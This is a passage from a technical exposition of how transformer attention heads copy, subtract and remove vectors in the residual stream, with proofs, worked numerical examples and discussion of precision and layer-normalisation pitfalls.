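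$R$ acts on queries and keys as well as values, so using it to delete the position coordinates would also stop a positional head from finding its target. Only $W_V$ should delete them. The lemma covers only what a layer adds to the stream; the old vector remains, so "moving" a token to another block leaves two copies. Yang and colleagues remove the original with a feed-forward layer, which can write $-x$ using two hidden units per coordinate, because $x=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$. Attention heads can also write negative copies.

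### The residual stream as write-once memory

Most constructions avoid deletion by having each layer write only to coordinates that are still zero. Later layers don't write to those coordinates. Addition then behaves like concatenation, since $(x,0)+(0,y)=(x,y)$. Yang and colleagues compare the result to a straight-line program, in which each line sets a new variable and can use all the earlier ones.

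The same idea lets two whole networks of widths $d_1$ and $d_2$ run side by side in a stream of width $d_1+d_2$. Zeros in the weight matrices keep each network from reading or changing the other's coordinates. Yang and colleagues state this result only for networks without layer normalisation, which would make each half depend on the other.

Write-once memory uses up width quickly. With $V$ tokens, $N$ positions and $H$ copying heads in each of $L$ layers, one-hot blocks need

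$$V+N+LHV$$

coordinates. For 1,000 tokens, 1,000 positions and two layers of four heads, that is already 10,000.

Copying positions along with tokens takes up even more space in the stream. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyzes a network with one copying head in each of its first two layers, where each head copies everything it finds. After the second layer, the stream contains eight embeddings, four of tokens and four of positions. The number doubles with every such layer because the source position has also accumulated copies. The value-output matrices rotate each embedding into its own subspace, from which a later head can read it. These subspaces serve the same purpose as the blocks above but don't have to align with individual coordinates.

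Trained networks can't give every result its own coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has coordinates, so the first 25 layers together have about 100 hidden units per coordinate. Attention heads are easier to keep separate, because each one works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and several can write to subspaces that don't overlap.

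### Separate blocks or one shared block

Suppose a sentence of three words ends in a full stop, and three heads at the full stop copy the words from three, two and one places back. Their outputs add, so the result depends on where each head writes. The table shows what the free coordinates at the full stop contain, with the words in the order dog, bites, man. (The coordinate for the full stop itself stays at zero and is left out.)

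| Where the heads write | "dog bites man" | "man bites dog" | Coordinates for $m$ heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks | 1 0 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 / 0 1 0 / 1 0 0 | $mV$ |
| One shared block | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | $V$ |
| One shared block, copies multiplied by 1, 2 and 4 | 1 2 4 | 4 2 1 | $V$ |

Separate blocks keep the words in order, and a linear map can read off any of the three, so n-gram models built from copying heads use them. The blocks require a wider stream. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) replaces concatenation with addition by placing blocks of $d$ coordinates in a stream of width $nd$.

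With a plain shared block, the two sentences produce identical vectors at the full stop, so a feed-forward layer there cannot recover who bit whom. The network still holds that information because each word keeps its embedding at its own position, but another head would have to copy it to the full stop.

The last row of the table shows that words can share a block and still keep their order. Each coordinate is a binary number whose digits record where the word occurred, so the order can be recovered even when a word repeats. For example, "dog dog man" gives 3 0 4. The factors 1, 2 and 3 would not work, because $1+2=3$.

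Storing the words as a sum saves width but makes them harder to read. No linear map $B$ can recover the first word from the sum, because its output would have to stay the same when the second word changes. $B$ would then have to send every word vector to the same place, which would make its output the same for every sentence. A feed-forward layer can extract the digits, but the next layer's queries and keys are linear, so they cannot read the digits directly from the sum.

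A shared block is the natural choice when the target is itself a sum. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, the scores for the next token are

$$\sum_k A_k\sum_{o\in I_k}\alpha_o\,x_{t-o},$$

where head $k$ averages the tokens at the offsets in its group $I_k$ with weights $\alpha_o$ and then applies $A_k$. All the heads write to the same coordinates, and nothing later needs to separate their contributions. The sum doesn't determine the heads, though. One head that averages the last two tokens equally and applies $A$ gives the same scores as two heads that read one token each and apply $A/2$.

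### How much one head can carry

The value matrix projects each vector down to the head's dimension, $d_{\text{head}}$, and the output matrix then expands it again, so the product $W_OW_V$ has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$. For GPT-2, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists a $768\times768$ value-output matrix with rank at most 64.

Copying a full $r$-dimensional space of vectors requires the value-output matrices of the heads involved to add up to the identity on that space. Ranks add at most, so

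$$H\,d_{\text{head}}\ \ge\ r .$$

The heads can reach this bound if they all use the same attention map and each copies a different slice of the coordinates. Copying the full residual stream in the smallest GPT-2 takes $768/64=12$ heads, which is every head in a layer.

The bound on linear copying doesn't limit how many different tokens a head can identify. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and copying them as one-hot vectors would take 786 heads of dimension 64. But 16 bits are enough to give each token its own code, and a single head can use a matrix $A$ to turn the one-hot vector into this code and copy it. A feed-forward layer at the receiving position can then restore the one-hot vector, using one hidden unit per token. The decoding works only if nearly all the attention is on one position, because an even mixture of two different codes has the value 1/2 wherever they differ and so doesn't match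 any token's code.

Many theorems define attention heads without the rank limit. Yang and colleagues let the value matrix be $d\times d$ and drop the output matrix, which would then add no expressive power. A "single head" in such a theorem may correspond to a whole layer of heads in a real model.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks divide up copying in a similar way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts. In one layer, they found that a single pair of parts, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. The subspaces those heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, so the heads were mostly not copying the same information. Bushnaq and colleagues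 suggest that this may let the layer carry more information than one head could, but they call the evidence weak. Heads would also be expected to overlap at about the random level if training had not coordinated them at all.

### A copy lemma with its proof

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, prove a lemma that uses a positional map and a copy matrix together. Their input is a list of examples, each an input vector $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, spread over two positions:

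$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1&0&x_2&0&\cdots\\0&y_1&0&y_2&\cdots\\p_1&p_2&p_3&p_4&\cdots\end{pmatrix}$$

Each column is one position. By the lemma, one attention head can copy every $x_i$ into the next column, so that each even column holds an input and its label. Later layers use these pairs to fit a linear regression.

The head uses a different kind of attention from softmax. The weight of source position $\ell$ for receiving position $k$ is $\frac1k\max(0,s_{k\ell})$, and the weights need not sum to 1. The position encoding contains $1$, $k$, $k^2$ and $k^3$, from which the query and key matrices produce

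$$q_k=(k^3,\;k^2,\;k),\qquad k_\ell=(-1,\;2\ell+2,\;-\ell^2-2\ell).$$

Multiplying out gives the score

$$s_{k\ell}=-k^3+k^2(2\ell+2)-k(\ell^2+2\ell)=k\,\big(1-(k-\ell-1)^2\big).$$

At $\ell=k-1$ the square is zero and the score is $k$. At every other visible position the square is at least 1, so the score is at most zero and the maximum sets it to 0. Dividing by $k$ leaves a weight of exactly 1 on the previous position and exactly 0 elsewhere. For example, at position 4 the scores are $-12$, $0$, $4$ and $0$, and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 0.

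The value matrix copies the $x$ coordinates. At an even position, the head reads $x_i$ from the previous position and adds it to empty coordinates, so the copy needs no extra width. At odd positions from the third onwards, the previous column has zeros in the $x$ coordinates, so the head adds nothing. The first position has no predecessor, and its score for itself is $1\cdot(1-1)=0$, so it stays unchanged. These cases cover every position, which proves the lemma.

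The proof is exact in real arithmetic. On a computer, terms as large as about $2k^3$ have to cancel and leave $k$. In 32-bit arithmetic, every term is exact up to about position 200, but beyond that rounding can introduce errors.

With softmax, the lemma would fail in a more basic way, because the first position would attend to itself and end up with $2x_1$ instead of $x_1$. Writing the copies to an unused block would leave the original vector intact, but the first position would still store its own vector as its predecessor's. Guo and colleagues also use square value matrices as wide as the residual stream. With heads of dimension $d_{\text{head}}$, copying input vectors with $d$ coordinates would take $\lceil d/d_{\text{head}}\rceil$ heads with the same attention map.

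## Heads that subtract, with a worked example

Copying heads add vectors to the residual stream, but many targets also require subtraction. Pairs of heads with opposite signs can compute the difference between two tokens or remove the small amounts that softmax includes from the wrong positions.

### Why one head is not enough

A softmax head averages its value vectors with positive weights. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) points out that this average always lies within the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them. If the values are the numbers 2, 3 and 7, the average lies between 2 and 7 whatever the scores are.

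The value-output matrix can reverse the sign, but only for every source position at once. Suppose a single positional head with value-output matrix $M$ had to output $x_3-x_2$ at position 4. Changing the token at position 3 from $b$ to $a$ has to change the output by $e_a-e_b$, and the same change at position 2 has to do the opposite:

$$A_{43}\,M(e_a-e_b)=e_a-e_b,\qquad A_{42}\,M(e_a-e_b)=-(e_a-e_b).$$

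Both attention weights are positive, so $M(e_a-e_b)$ would have to point in two opposite directions. An earlier feed-forward layer could store the negative of a token at certain positions, but every position that reads it through the same head gets the same sign. In general, the minus sign has to come from the value-output matrix of a second head.

Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, argue that ordinary transformers lose little by having only positive attention weights, because their value and output matrices already supply the signs. They tested this with differential attention, in which each head uses the difference between two softmax maps. In an ordinary transformer with 70 million parameters, differential attention lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) only from 21.09 to 21.00. Each figure comes from a single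 training run, and repeated runs of another model in the same experiments varied by about 0.12, so the difference may be noise. In a Backpack model, which predicts the next word from a weighted sum of word vectors that are the same in every context, perplexity fell from 24.60 to 23.52. Adding the two maps instead of subtracting them gave 24.30, so most of the gain came from the subtraction.

### What two heads can do together

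Take two positional heads with attention maps $P$ and $Q$. Let their value-output matrices be $aM$ and $-bM$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive multipliers. Together they output

$$(aP-bQ)\,X M^\top .$$

We can write a table $S$ as $aP-bQ$ exactly when all its rows have the same sum. The condition is necessary because every row of $P$ and $Q$ sums to 1, so every row of $S$ must sum to $a-b$.

To prove it, split $S$ into $S^+-S^-$, where $S^+$ contains the positive entries and $S^-$ the absolute values of the negative ones. Let $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ be the sums of their $i$-th rows, and let $c_0=s_i^+-s_i^-$ be the common row sum. Choose $b$ larger than every $s_i^-$ and set $a=b+c_0$. Then spread the slack $b-s_i^-$ evenly over the $n$ visible positions:

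$$aP_{ij}=S^+_{ij}+\frac{b-s_i^-}{n},\qquad bQ_{ij}=S^-_{ij}+\frac{b-s_i^-}{n}.$$

The rows on the left sum to $s_i^++b-s_i^-=a$ and those on the right to $b$, so the rows of $P$ and $Q$ sum to 1. Every entry is positive, so applying softmax to the scores $\ln P_{ij}$ and $\ln Q_{ij}$ gives exactly $P$ and $Q$. When we subtract, the slack cancels and leaves $S$.

For the row $(2,-1,0)$, the negative entries total 1, so any $b$ above 1 will do. With $b=2.5$ the slack is 1.5, or 0.5 per position:

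$$(2.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)-(0.5,\ 1.5,\ 0.5)=(2,-1,0).$$

The first head has weights $\tfrac57,\tfrac17,\tfrac17$ and multiplier 3.5. The second has weights $\tfrac15,\tfrac35,\tfrac15$ and multiplier 2.5.

*Patch Attention Wisely* (Chen, Chen and Wang, 2026) uses this decomposition for time-series forecasting. The model cuts the history into patches, and a single forecast token reads all of them with weights that may be negative. With only one receiving position, there is only one row, so the condition on equal sums holds automatically. The model adds the same small number $\varepsilon$ to the positive and the negative parts before taking logarithms, which has the same effect as spreading the slack.

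Skianis and colleagues fix the multipliers and ask which rows are possible. For $a=1$ and $b=\lambda$ with $0<\lambda<1$, they prove that the possible rows are those that sum to $1-\lambda$ and whose negative entries total at most $\lambda$ in absolute value. Softmax can only approach the rows that reach this limit, because those rows require attention weights of exactly zero.

$Q$ can also be uniform, so that only the first head needs a special attention map, but the multipliers must then be larger. For $(2,-1,0)$, $b$ must exceed 3, and $b=6$ gives $(4,1,2)-(2,2,2)$. Two heads are enough when the target applies the same matrix $M$ to every source position, but targets that apply different matrices to different positions generally need more.

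#### How large the heads must be

The scores $\ln P_{ij}$ still have to come from queries and keys. If these have $d_{\text{key}}$ coordinates, the table of scores has rank at most $d_{\text{key}}$, so an arbitrary table for $n$ positions can require a head dimension close to $n$. For this reason, *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proposes setting the head size to the sequence length instead of shrinking it as the number of heads grows.

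Sparse maps need much lower rank. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) cites a result that rank $\log n$ is enough for any sparse attention pattern. According to *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), that result assumes a fixed error and a fixed sparsity. It therefore doesn't guarantee exact cancellation, which depends on both maps having exactly the intended weights. The uniform map is the easiest to build, because setting $W_Q=0$ makes every score zero.

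#### A position with zero value

Equal row sums can be restrictive. Suppose every position should output its own token minus the previous one, except the first position, which has no predecessor and should output $x_1$. The first row then sums to 1 and the others to 0. Two heads cannot do this directly, because the later rows require $a=b$ and the first position can attend only to itself, so its output is $(a-b)x_1=0$.

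A start token solves the problem if the value matrix sends it to zero. Attention to the start token then adds nothing to the output but still counts towards the row sum. With the start token in the first column, the rows for three ordinary tokens become

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&0&0\\0&-1&1&0\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and every row sums to 0. The same method works for any table, since the extra column can hold whatever each row lacks. With a start token of zero value, two heads can therefore produce any fixed mixing of positions that the causal mask allows.

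### The difference between two tokens

The input is "dog bites man" followed by a full stop, and the aim is to write $x_3-x_2$, here "man" minus "bites", at position 4. The residual stream has four token coordinates (for dog, bites, man and the full stop), four position coordinates and four free ones.

Both heads have queries and keys with a single coordinate, so $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}=1$. Let $\pi_k^\top$ be the row vector that reads the $k$-th position coordinate. The weights are

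$$W_Q=5\,\pi_4^\top,\qquad W_K^{+}=\pi_3^\top,\qquad W_K^{-}=\pi_2^\top,$$

$$W_V=\begin{pmatrix}I&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O^{+}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\I\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O^{-}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\-I\end{pmatrix}.$$

At position 4, the query is 5. The positive head has the scores $(0,0,5,0)$ and the negative head $(0,5,0,0)$. In each head, softmax gives the target the weight

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+3}=\frac{148.41}{151.41}\approx 0.980$$

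and each other position $1/151.41\approx0.0066$. The heads write the following numbers into the free coordinates:

| | dog | bites | man | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive head | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | 0.9802 | 0.0066 |
| Negative head | −0.0066 | −0.9802 | −0.0066 | −0.0066 |
| Sum | 0 | −0.9736 | 0.9736 | 0 |

The leaks from positions 1 and 4 cancel completely, because both heads give those positions the same weight. At positions 2 and 3, each head's leak slightly reduces the other head's main term. What remains is exactly

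$$\frac{e^5-1}{e^5+3}\,(x_3-x_2)\approx 0.974\,(x_3-x_2).$$

The coefficients don't depend on the tokens, so the same equation holds for dense embeddings; one-hot tokens only make the result easy to read. Multiplying both output matrices by $151.41/147.41\approx1.027$ removes the factor and leaves $x_3-x_2$. Rescaling can't correct the positive head alone, because it would also enlarge that head's leaks.

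The first three positions have a query of 0, so each head averages all the tokens it can attend to. The two averages are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they cancel and the free coordinates stay at zero there.

The cancellation depends on equal gaps. If the negative head had a gap of 6 instead of 5, it would give its target 0.9926 and each other position 0.0025. The sum would be 0.0041 for "dog" and the full stop, −0.986 for "bites" and 0.978 for "man". Changing the two multipliers would not fix this, because removing "dog" would require the negative head's multiplier to be 2.7 times as large as the positive head's, which would make the weight on "bites" much larger in magnitude than the weight on "man".

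### Exact copying with finite scores

Subtraction can also make an ordinary copy exact. Suppose a head can see four positions and gives its target five times as much weight as each of the others. The gap is only $\ln5\approx1.61$, and three eighths of the attention goes to the wrong positions. Now double this head's output and subtract a head that attends uniformly. With the target in the third position,

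$$2\left(\tfrac18,\ \tfrac18,\ \tfrac58,\ \tfrac18\right)-\left(\tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14\right)=(0,0,1,0).$$

The two heads copy the target exactly.

For a prefix of any length $t$, we can use the general decomposition. The desired row has a single 1 and no negative entries, so the slack is all of $b$. Write $b=1/c$ for some positive number $c$, which gives $a=1+1/c$. Then $aP$ must be $1+\frac{1}{ct}$ at the target and $\frac1{ct}$ elsewhere. The target's weight is therefore $1+ct$ times that of any other position, and the gap has to be

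$$g=\ln(1+ct).$$

To check this, note that the softmax denominator is $(1+ct)+(t-1)=t(1+c)$. The pair of heads gives the target

$$\left(1+\frac1c\right)\frac{1+ct}{t(1+c)}-\frac1{ct}=\frac{1+ct}{ct}-\frac{1}{ct}=1,$$

and every other position

$$\left(1+\frac1c\right)\frac{1}{t(1+c)}-\frac1{ct}=\frac1{ct}-\frac1{ct}=0.$$

The four-position example is the case $c=1$, $t=4$: the gap is $\ln5$ and the multipliers are 2 and 1.

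The gap has to grow with $t$ because, under a causal mask, later positions see longer prefixes while the multipliers stay the same. If the gap stayed at $\ln 5$ for a prefix of eight, the heads would copy 0.71 of the target and 0.04 of each other token. With one-hot positions, multiplying row $t$ of the score matrix by $\ln(1+ct)$ fixes this. A position with no valid target can attend to a start token whose value vector is zero, which counts as one of the $t$ visible positions.

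The constant $c$ sets a trade-off between the size of the scores and the size of the multipliers:

| $c$ | Multipliers | Gap at $t=4$ | Gap at $t=1{,}000$ | Target's weight at $t=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 and 10 | 0.34 | 4.62 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 1.61 | 6.91 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.1 and 0.1 | 3.71 | 9.21 | 0.91 |

In the first row, the copying head gives the target only 9% of its attention at $t=1{,}000$, but the copy is still exact. A single softmax head with a gap of 8.99 gives the target 89% but has an error of up to 0.11.

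The same method produces weighted averages. If offset $o$ should get the weight $\alpha_o$ and these weights sum to 1, the scores are $\ln(1+ct\alpha_o)$ for the chosen offsets and 0 for the rest. With 100 visible positions, $c=1$ and target weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first head has scores $\ln51$, $\ln31$ and $\ln21$ at the chosen offsets. The other 97 positions each add 1 to the softmax denominator, which is $51+31+21+97=200$. Doubling the head's attention weights gives 0.51, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.01 for each remaining position. The uniform head subtracts 0.01 everywhere, which leaves the target weights at the chosen offsets and 0 elsewhere.

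#### Recovering negative scores

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, uses a second head to approximate linear attention, which omits softmax and uses the raw scores as weights, including negative ones. For small $s$, $e^s\approx1+s$, so softmax over $n$ positions gives position $j$ a weight of roughly $(1+s_j)/n$. The second head can subtract the unwanted $1/n$.

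The simplest choice for the second head is uniform attention. For the scores 0.1, −0.1 and 0, softmax gives 0.3672, 0.3006 and 0.3322. Subtracting one third from each and multiplying by 3 gives 0.1015, −0.0982 and −0.0033, close to the original scores. This is an approximation, unlike the exact copy above, and it gets worse as the scores grow.

### Removing the residual

Each layer adds its output to the old vector, so a layer whose heads produce the table $S$ applies $I+S$ to the coordinates it writes to. To replace a token, the heads must therefore subtract the old token as well as add the new one.

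An attention head can remove the residual by attending to its own position with the value-output matrix $-I$. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes the same head with the opposite sign, which replaces a residual connection. The head must be able to select its own position, and its internal dimension must equal the model's width. To remove only one block of coordinates, it needs no more dimensions than the block has.

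For example, two heads can replace every token with its predecessor without using extra coordinates. The positive head attends to the previous position and the negative head to the current one, so at position 3

$$x_3+(x_2-x_3)=x_2 .$$

The first position can attend only to itself, so the two outputs cancel and that position keeps its token. "Dog bites man" becomes "dog dog bites". The value matrices read only the token coordinates, which leaves the position vectors intact.

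This replacement is exact under softmax if both heads have the gap $\ln(1+ct)$ and the multipliers are $1+1/c$ and $-(1+1/c)$. On its own, copying the predecessor exactly would require subtracting a uniform head, and removing the current token exactly would require adding one. The two uniform heads cancel, so the construction can omit them.

A feed-forward layer can remove the residual without any attention, using the pairs of hidden units that write $-x$. Yang and colleagues add these units to a layer that already has the weights $W_1,b_1,W_2,b_2$:

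$$W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}W_1\\I\\-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad b_1'=\begin{pmatrix}b_1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2'=\begin{pmatrix}W_2&-I&I\end{pmatrix},\qquad b_2'=b_2 .$$

The new layer with its residual connection returns exactly what the old layer would return without one. Removing the whole stream takes $2d$ hidden units, half of the $4d$ that feed-forward layers typically have.

### Merging inputs with their labels

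Von Oswald and colleagues use both copying and removal to prepare data for linear regression. Their regression layer requires each token to contain an input $x$ and its label $y$, but in the sequence these are separate tokens, $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$, so a first layer has to merge each input with the label that follows it.

Each token consists of its content and a one-hot position vector $p_j$, in two blocks of equal size. Let $L$ be the matrix that shifts a position forward, so that $Lp_j=p_{j+1}$. One head is enough for the merging:

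$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&L\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&I\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\I&-L^\top\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O=I .$$

(The published version has the same shift matrix in $W_Q$ and $W_V$, but the value matrix needs the transpose, which shifts backwards.)

Without a causal mask, position $j$ can attend to position $j+1$. There the head reads the label $y$ and the position vector $p_{j+1}$. It shifts the position vector back to $p_j$ and subtracts it from the label. The receiving token becomes

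$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\p_j\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\y-p_j\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}.$$

The label has replaced the position vector. A single head can do this because everything it subtracts can be calculated from the token it attends to, so it doesn't need opposite signs for two source positions.

The proposition covers both linear and softmax attention, but with these matrices it is exact only for linear attention, where the score of 1 at the next position is the attention weight and all other weights are 0. Under softmax with 20 tokens, a score of 1 for the target and 0 for the others gives the target a weight of only $e/(e+19)\approx0.125$. Much larger queries would bring that weight close to 1, but a single head would still merge the tokens only approximately.

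The merging also creates spare tokens, because each label picks up the input that follows it. Take two examples of the rule $y=2x+1$, namely $(2,5)$ and $(3,7)$:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Merging head only | (2, 5) | (5, 3) | (3, 7) | 7 and its position vector |
| With a removing head | (2, 5) | 0 | (3, 7) | 0 |

The spare pair $(5,3)$ would count as a training example, although the rule maps 5 to 11. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore propose a layer with two heads that subtracts each label token from itself, leaving zero.

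They describe this layer in words, but its matrices are easy to write down. In the merging head, the columns of $L$ for label positions are zero, so label tokens have zero queries. In the removing head, each label position attends to itself with value-output matrix $-I$, and all input positions have zero queries. Under linear attention, a head outputs zero for any token with a zero query. In the regression layer that follows, each token contributes the product of its input and its prediction error, so a zero token contributes nothing.

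Under softmax, a head with a zero query outputs a uniform average of the values instead of zero. To output zero, each of the two heads would need to attend to a position whose value is zero. The zero tokens would also still receive attention in later layers, because a score of 0 adds $e^0=1$ to the softmax sum.

### What can go wrong

Subtracting two large numbers to get a small one magnifies errors. Take the exact copy with $t=4$ and $c=0.001$, whose multipliers are 1,001 and 1,000. The copying head gives its target a weight of 0.25075 and each other position 0.24975. If the computer rounds these weights to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, all four become 0.25. The pair of heads then outputs

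$$1001\times0.25-1000\times0.25=0.25$$

for every position, which is a plain average with no trace of the target. With $c=1$, the weights $\tfrac58$, $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac14$ are exact binary fractions, and rounding them to the same format changes nothing.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for errors in the scores. If every score is within $\delta$ of its intended value, the resulting weights on the source positions change by at most $2\delta(a+b)$ in total, where $a$ and $b$ are the multipliers and the value vector has length 1. The bound depends on the sum of the multipliers, while the intended result depends on their difference. Multipliers of 2 and 1 therefore have the same intended result as 1,001 and 1,000, but the bound is $6\delta$ for the first pair and $4002\delta$ for the second. Very small multipliers also have a drawback, because they require larger gaps.

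Layer normalisation can make a head that removes the residual subtract the wrong amount, because current transformers usually normalise a vector before a layer reads it but add the layer's output to the original vector. For example, normalisation turns $(3,-3)$ into $(1,-1)$, so subtracting the normalised vector leaves $(2,-2)$. Multiplying the head's output by 3 would fix this vector, but a fixed multiplier works at every position only if all the vectors have the same standard deviation. Removal by a feed-forward layer has the same problem.

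Two heads that subtract different source positions are safer because both read the same normalised vectors, but normalisation can still change their scores. In the "dog bites man" example, if normalisation shrinks the vector at position 2 more than the one at position 3, the two heads no longer have equal gaps and their leaks no longer cancel.

An erased token can also cause trouble in the next layer. If all its coordinates are exactly zero, its standard deviation is zero, and normalisation divides zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the variance, often $10^{-5}$. But if the subtraction leaves a small error, dividing by the square root of that constant can multiply the error by up to 316.

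## What the proofs assume about embeddings

Copying works for any embedding. A head with fixed attention weights $A_{ij}$ and value-output matrix $M$ outputs $\sum_j A_{ij}Mx_j$, whether the vectors $x_j$ are one-hot, dense or all equal. The proofs need assumptions about the embeddings only for attending by position alone, removing the position vector from the copy, and reading the token off the result.

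| Assumption | Step that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Token vectors are distinct | Telling two tokens apart anywhere in the network |
| Token vectors are linearly independent | Reading how much of each token a sum contains; sending each token to a vector of one's choice |
| Token vectors are orthogonal | Using the embeddings themselves as readout vectors |
| Token and position spans meet only at zero | Copying a token without its position, using one matrix |
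| Position vectors are bounded | Fixing in advance how large the network's numbers can get |
| Arithmetic is exact | Cancelling leaks completely; separating close position codes |
| There is no layer normalisation | Reading one block without the others changing its scale |

### Distinct, independent and orthogonal tokens

Suppose that dog, bites and man have the one-dimensional embeddings 1, 2 and 3. A feed-forward layer can distinguish the words because their embeddings are distinct. But man minus bites equals bites minus dog, and the average of dog and man equals bites, so later layers that receive only these results cannot distinguish the combinations that produced them.

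If the token embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_V$ are linearly independent, each token $t$ has a readout vector $u_t$ with $u_t^\top e_t=1$ and $u_t^\top e_s=0$ for every other token $s$. The dot product of $u_t$ with a weighted sum of embeddings is then exactly the coefficient of $e_t$ in that sum. Linear independence requires the embeddings to have at least $V$ coordinates.

If the embeddings are also orthogonal and have length 1, each is its own readout vector. Otherwise the readout vectors can be long. Two unit embeddings one degree apart have readout vectors of length $1/\sin 1^\circ\approx57$, which can magnify an error in the stream by that factor. With exact arithmetic and no layer normalisation, the length doesn't matter, because an invertible matrix turns independent vectors into one-hot ones, and the network's weights can absorb that matrix.

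Identifying a single token takes far fewer coordinates than measuring the parts of a sum of embeddings. Two are enough if the embeddings are points on a circle, like Hampe and colleagues' dictionary keys. But with 50,257 evenly spaced tokens, the correct token's score is only $8\times10^{-9}$ higher than the next highest, which is less than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1.

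### Tokens and positions in one space

In the "dog bites man" example, tokens and positions had separate coordinates. Now add them in one space, so that $x_i=e_{t_i}+p_i$. If the rows of $E$ and $P$ are the token and position vectors, a positional head outputs

$$AXM^\top=AEM^\top+APM^\top .$$

Only the first term depends on the tokens. After rescaling, the two heads that subtract position 2 from position 3 therefore write

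$$x_3-x_2=(e_{\text{man}}-e_{\text{bites}})+(p_3-p_2).$$

The second bracket is the same for every sentence, so a feed-forward layer can subtract it as a constant. Here is an example with deliberately awkward vectors:

$$e_{\text{dog}}=(1,0,0,0),\quad e_{\text{bites}}=(0,1,0,0),\quad e_{\text{man}}=(0,0,1,0),$$
$$p_2=(0,1,0,1),\quad p_3=(0,0,1,1).$$

| Words at positions 2 and 3 | $x_3-x_2$ | After subtracting $p_3-p_2$ |
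|---|---|---|
| bites man | (0, −2, 2, 0) | (0, −1, 1, 0) |
| man bites | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −1, 0) |
| bites dog | (1, −2, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |

The corrected column is right in every row, but the heads could not have used these vectors to select tokens by position, because "man" at position 2 and "bites" at position 3 are both $(0,1,1,1)$ and therefore have identical keys. The attention map would have to come from elsewhere, such as a table of numbers added to the scores. For keys to depend on position alone, the embeddings must have some direction along which the value differs between positions but is the same for every token at a given position.

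A constant can remove the unwanted $p_j$ only when the source positions are known. A content-based head reads from different positions on different inputs, so $p_j$ varies. Removing it then requires a matrix $D$ with $De_t=e_t$ for every token and $Dp_j=0$ for every position. Such a matrix exists exactly when the span of the token embeddings and the span of the position embeddings share only the zero vector, since $D$ would have to map any nonzero shared vector $w$ to both $w$ and 0. If the $V$ token embeddings are linearly independent, and so are the $N$ position embeddings, the residual stream therefore needs at least $V+N$ dimensions.

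When a pair of heads subtracts the previous token at every position, the leftover position term $p_i-p_{i-1}$ depends on $i$, so the correction must too. Sometimes this term is small enough to ignore. For example, its length is $2\sin(\pi/1000)\approx0.006$ for 1,000 positions evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1.

### How much width the assumptions cost

Some proofs need far more than $V+N$ coordinates. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which the model must repeat the token before a trigger whenever one of a few trigger tokens appears, and otherwise follow a fixed table of next-token probabilities. The paper's existence proof gives every combination of token and position its own orthonormal vector, which takes at least $VN+1$ dimensions. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, that minimum would be 51,463,169.

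The width comes from the scores they prescribe. A trigger gives its predecessor the score $\lambda$ and every other position 0, while any other token gives a positive score only to the start token. No query matrix can produce this from $e_t+p_i$, because

$$(e_t+p_i)-(e_t+p_j)-(e_s+p_i)+(e_s+p_j)=0,$$

and every matrix preserves that equation. If $t$ is a trigger and $s$ is not, the prescribed queries break it: the two queries for $s$ are equal and cancel, but the two for $t$ point to different predecessors.

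Other scores also work for this task. Suppose every token's score for its predecessor is $\lambda$, and every non-trigger also has a much larger score $\alpha$ for the start token, whose value is zero. As $\lambda$ grows and $\alpha$ grows sufficiently faster, triggers attend to their predecessors and all other tokens attend to the start token. The token and the position contribute separately to the query, so about $V+N$ coordinates are enough, or 51,281 for GPT-2.

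Guo, Pai and colleagues chose the large width to keep the proof simple, and suggest that nearly orthogonal vectors could reduce it to well above $\log(VN)$. The formula that Yang and colleagues give for such vectors, with dot products of at most $\tfrac14$, puts numbers on this. It is generous, because it guarantees that random vectors almost always work. To show only that suitable vectors exist, we can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms. Two random vectors with entries $\pm1/\sqrt m$ have a dot product above $\varepsilon$ in size with probability at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. Some choice of $N$ vectors therefore works whenever

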